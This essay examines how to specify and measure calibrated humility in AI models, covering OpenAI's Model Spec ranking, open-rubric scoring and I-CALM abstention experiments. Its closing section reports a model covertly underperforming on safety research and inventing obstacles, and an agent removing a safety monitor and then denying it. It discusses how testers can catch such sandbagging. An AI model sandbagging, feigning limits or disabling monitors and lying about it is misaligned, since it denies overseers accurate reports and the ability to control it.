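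OpenAI publishes its target as the Model Spec, a long description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. An earlier update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

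Kalai and colleagues found that the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec addresses the choice between answering and abstaining only by ranking a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, so the ranking probably still describes what OpenAI wants.

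The ranking orders the outcomes but doesn't set how much better one is than another, so any error penalty above zero fits it. With a penalty of 0.01, a model should answer whenever it is more than about 1% sure, and with a penalty of 99, only when it is at least 99% sure. A model that guesses at 2% confidence and one that declines at 98% could therefore both comply with the ranking.

Worked examples could fill the gap if they covered close calls. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases.

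Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October update widened the difference. A description of good character may carry over better to situations that nobody foresaw. But asking for candour doesn't settle how sure a model should be before it speaks up either, because two candid people can disagree about whether 60% is enough.

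OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. In its own tests, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. Such a score is only as precise as the target. If the target doesn't specify how bad an error is, the grader has to decide that when scoring a borderline abstention.

A vague instruction leaves a lot to the model. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told three models to reply "I don't know" when uncertain, then asked them questions from PopQA, a set that includes many obscure facts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29%, and the small Llama 3 8B 0.2%. Llama's more limited knowledge doesn't explain the difference, because it got about 30% of the questions right without the instruction and withheld almost all of those answers with it.

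### Writing the penalty into the question

Kalai and colleagues remove this ambiguity with open rubrics, which include the scoring rule with the question. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point, a wrong one lose 3 and an abstention earn 0. Alternatively, a right answer could earn full credit, an abstention 75% and an error nothing. The two versions are equivalent, and under both the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues used the second because it is easier to understand.

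They tested open rubrics by extending the SimpleQA experiment described earlier, in which four models each abstained when their two answers to a question disagreed. The models answered the 4,326 questions again, with and without this consistency check, under stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table shows points per 100 questions, first for the model alone and then, after the arrow, for the model with the check.

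| Model | No penalty, not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowered ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column. But when the scoring was stated, it raised all four models' scores at every penalty, including 3 and 9. A developer who used open rubrics would therefore have a reason to adopt the check.

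When the stated penalty was 0, the rubric required the models to answer every question, so the check picked the better of two answers instead of withholding both. The small gains in that column come from having a second attempt. They show that a model can limit its caution to questions where errors are penalized, but they don't show that abstaining is harmless under accuracy grading.

Stating the penalty also helped without the check. When the penalty was 1, stating it raised Grok 4's score by 20 points and GPT-5's by 13. Grok 4 gained about as much from the stated penalty alone as from the check alone.

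Ordinary grading can hide how much a model knows when it abstains. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of the questions right, got 30% wrong, and abstained on about 33%. When instructed to guess in the rubric, it got 46% right. If its other answers stayed much the same, it guessed right on about 27% of the questions it had abstained on. It trailed GPT-5 by 12 points in ordinary accuracy, but by only 4 when both models guessed.

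At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain every time. These scores mean that more than a quarter of each model's definite answers were wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than a tenth at a penalty of 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. An open rubric specifies how confident a model should be before it answers, but the model still has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

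### Announcing payoffs in the prompt

Zong and colleagues tried a more detailed prompt, called I-CALM. The prompt instructs the model to give a confidence score with each answer and states the payoffs, usually +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. At those payoffs, answering is worthwhile only above 70% confidence. The prompt also lists five principles, including "Do not make assumptions without evidence."

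To find out which abstentions were needless, the researchers added a second stage in which the model had to give its best guess on every question it had abstained from. They could then count how many of its wrong answers it had withheld in the first stage (errors caught) and how many of its right answers it had given (right answers kept).

The table compares three methods on PopQA. The "confidence cut-off" releases the answers with the highest stated confidence, about as many as I-CALM released.

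| Model | Method | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Errors caught | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Told it may say "I don't know" | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
| GPT-5 mini | Confidence cut-off | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Told it may say "I don't know" | 70% | 33% | 47% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Confidence cut-off | 71% | 33% | 48% | 85% |
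| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 50% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | Told it may say "I don't know" | 0.2% | 12% | 100% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Confidence cut-off | 45% | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 69% | 81% |

Zong and colleagues add the last two columns and subtract 100% to get a single score for how well a model targets its abstentions. They report that I-CALM improved this score by an average of 28.7% over the confidence cut-off. Most of that gain came from Llama, the weakest model, whose score rose 78%. Gemini's score rose 16%, and GPT-5 mini's fell 8%. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, the full prompt did better than versions without the principles or the reward for abstaining.

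I-CALM didn't get the models to follow the payoffs it announced. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 mini gave about 36 right answers and 20 wrong ones and abstained on 44, which earns

36.4 − 20.0 + 0.4 × 43.6 ≈ 34 points.

Abstaining on everything would have earned 40. By the same calculation, Gemini earned about 37 and Llama about 21. All three models answered too often for the payoffs they were given, as did the four larger models at high penalties in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues.

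A test of extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini, using the prompt without the principles, suggests why.

| Payoffs: right / wrong / abstain | Confidence above which answering pays | Errors caught | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | Never | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 changed almost nothing, although the model should then have answered only when it was nearly certain. Offering 40 points for abstaining had a large effect, but the model still gave two thirds of its right answers when it should have given none. It seems to react to how attractive the prompt makes abstaining sound, without working out a threshold. Wang, Zhou and colleagues had also found that models answered almost everything at penalties of up to 100.

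A developer therefore can't assume that writing a penalty into a prompt or a specification will produce the matching behaviour. The penalty has to be part of the training, and tests at several penalties should show whether the model's threshold moves. The broad principles still seem worth including, because adding them helped Gemini and Llama choose when to abstain more than announcing a reward for abstaining did.

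### One question at two levels of stakes

Zong and colleagues open with the example of someone injured in an accident who needs to know how long they have to file a claim. Whether a friend should answer depends on what the friend knows and how much harm a wrong answer could do. This case is a good test of a humility target.

Suppose a model is 70% sure that the deadline for filing an injury claim is two years. One user is a novelist who wants a believable deadline for a character, so a wrong answer does a quarter as much harm as a right one does good (L = 0.25). Another user was injured and may lose the claim by relying on a wrong date, so a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good (L = 9). If the model could only answer plainly or abstain, its confidence threshold for answering would be 20% for the novelist and 90% for the injured person.

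A specific doubt adds a third option, such as "Two years, I think, but I'm not sure that applies to claims against a city." Some assumptions are needed to compare it with the others. Say that the doubt lowers the value of a right answer from 1 to 0.8, because the user spends time checking it, and cuts the harm from a wrong answer to a quarter, because most users who check will find the error. With p as the chance that the answer is right, the doubtful answer is better than abstaining when

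0.8p > 0.25L(1 − p),

and the plain answer is better than the doubtful one when

0.2p > 0.75L(1 − p).

The single threshold becomes two.

| Best reply from memory | Novelist (L = 0.25) | Injured person (L = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Below 7% | Below 74% |
| Answer with a specific doubt | 7–48% | 74–97% |
| Answer plainly | Above 48% | Above 97% |

The middle range exists only if hedging reduces the harm of wrong answers by a larger proportion than it reduces the value of right ones. A hedge that users ignore has no effect, and one that puts them off right and wrong answers equally is no better than sometimes abstaining at random.

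Often the model doesn't have to rely on memory. Suppose searching would make it 95% sure, and asking where the accident happened and then searching would make it 99% sure. Both cause some delay. A right answer is worth perhaps ten times as much to the injured person as to the novelist, so the same delay matters a tenth as much relative to the value of the answer. The table sets the penalty for searching at 0.5 for the novelist and 0.05 for the injured person, and the penalty for asking and then searching at 0.7 and 0.07.

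| Reply when the model starts out 70% sure | Novelist | Injured person |
|---|---|---|
| Answer plainly | 0.63 | −2.00 |
| Answer with a specific doubt | 0.54 | −0.12 |
| Search, then answer plainly | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Ask, search, then answer plainly | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Abstain with a reason | 0 | 0 |

The novelist should get a plain answer at once, and the injured person should get a question. If the injured person won't say where the accident happened, the model should search and mention its remaining doubt. At 95% confidence, mentioning the doubt raises the answer's value from 0.45 to 0.60. If the model can't search either, it should abstain. Somewhat different assumptions would change these figures but wouldn't change the order of the options much.

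A written target based on this example could contain five instructions:

1. Use the penalty that the user or developer has stated. If there isn't one, judge it from the context.
2. If a missing detail would change the answer and an error would matter, ask for it.
3. Search when the likely gain in accuracy is worth the delay.
4. Then answer plainly, answer with a doubt about a particular detail, or abstain, depending on how sure you are and what an error would cost.
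5. When abstaining, name what is missing and where the user could find it.

The fifth instruction can do only a little to keep users happy, since giving reasons for abstaining did little to make up for repeated abstentions in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. It is meant to leave the user with a next step. Asking the user a question is easy to overlook as an option when an evaluation allows only right, wrong and abstained. Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for, and each invented an expansion. A person would probably have asked where the user had seen it.

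### Measures that catch both failures

A model can score well on any single measure of humility with a trivial strategy. It can avoid all errors by never answering, or flag all its doubtful answers by hedging everything. Calibration is also an incomplete measure. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that was always right but always claimed 0% confidence would never hallucinate, yet would have the worst possible calibration error.

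Each behaviour in the target therefore needs two measures. In the table, "candidate answer" means the answer the model gives or, if it abstains at first, the answer it gives when the tester insists.

| Behaviour | Should be high | Should be low |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | Share of wrong candidate answers withheld | Share of right candidate answers withheld |
| Hedging | Share of wrong answers with a doubt about the detail that is wrong | Share of right answers with a doubt |
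| Asking | Share of incomplete questions on which the model asks for the missing detail | Share of complete questions on which it asks anyway |
| Revising | Share of wrong answers corrected after a good reason | Share of right answers dropped after a bad one |

The first row uses the two-stage method of Zong and colleagues, and the last row is the earlier test for deference. A tester should expect some failures in the right-hand column even from a good model. If the target is to express doubt when confidence is between 74% and 97%, most answers with doubts will be right.

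How to weigh the two abstention measures depends on the penalty. Let R and W be the shares of candidate answers that are right and wrong. The model's average score is then

R × (share of right answers kept) − L × W × (1 − share of errors caught).

On the combined score used by Zong and colleagues, I-CALM does better for GPT-5 mini than a simpler prompt that just allows "I don't know". But per 100 questions, I-CALM gave about 36 right answers and 20 wrong ones, while the simpler prompt gave 23 and 6. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses about one, the two prompts score about the same. If a wrong answer loses three points, the simpler prompt scores about 3 and I-CALM about −24. A developer should report the shares of both right and wrong answers, then compare models using penalties that fit the product.

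### What could go wrong with a fixed target

Hardly anyone tells an assistant how serious an error would be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness of open rubrics, and suggest that tests without stated penalties could measure whether a model can judge an error's severity. OpenAI similarly writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, and the new Spec has a section on using context such as earlier conversations.

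Guessing the stakes is risky, but the model can often choose a reply that is reasonable whether they are high or low. Suppose it has the 70% answer about the filing deadline, can't search, and doesn't know whether the user is the novelist or the injured person. On the assumptions above, it should answer and state a specific doubt if the chance of high stakes is between about 0.4% and 32%, a range that includes one injured person for every 200 novelists. It should answer plainly if the chance is lower and abstain if it is higher.

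The model should also reveal its assumptions. In a passage of the Spec quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. An assistant does this if it silently withholds an answer because it has judged the question too serious. If it instead writes "If you're relying on this for a real claim, check it with the court", the user can correct the assumption.

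People also differ in how much uncertainty they will tolerate, so no default will suit everyone. The target can let users change the confidence threshold for answering, but not the confidence the model reports. If a user asks for a best guess, the model should give one, even at 30% confidence, and call it a guess. It shouldn't claim to be sure because the user dislikes doubt. Under the new Spec, according to Constantin, models already shouldn't tell people what they want to hear. Mowshowitz notes that users can explicitly override many of the Spec's principles, within limits set by OpenAI and the application's developer, so its structure suits adjustable thresholds. The developer of a medical assistant might set a minimum threshold that users can't lower, particularly because the people who most wanted definite answers in the study by Nahar and colleagues were also worse at spotting false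 ones.

Stock disclaimers are a harder problem, because a model could satisfy a carelessly written target by adding "I may be wrong, so please verify this" to every reply. This can be detected with the paired measures. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right and 40 are wrong. A model that hedges every answer hedges 100% of both the wrong and the right ones, a difference of zero. A model that hedges 28 of the wrong answers and 9 of the right ones hedges 70% and 15%, a difference of 55 points. Requiring the doubt to name the detail that is wrong makes the test stricter, because a general disclaimer would not count.

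That requirement only works where testers have an answer key. For open-ended advice, testers could show readers the reply and ask which part they would check. If readers can't name one, the hedge is uninformative, however it is worded.

A model may also say it can't do something that it can. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had covertly underperformed on some safety research tasks, in some cases inventing obstacles. Constantin mentions another OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A target that rewards models for claiming limits could let this sort of behaviour pass as humility.

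The two-stage test offers little protection here. It assumes that a model tries its best when the tester insists on an answer. If the model holds back both times, its abstention looks justified. Testers would need evidence from outside the conversation. They could present the same task in a setting where the model has no apparent reason to hold back, compare the model with its earlier versions, or examine its working. A large unexplained gap in performance would suggest that the model was hiding an ability, though it could also mean that the task's wording affects performance. For the same reason, a developer should reward "I can't" only when the limit is real. Where nobody can establish that, the target can't safely count an admission of inability as humility.
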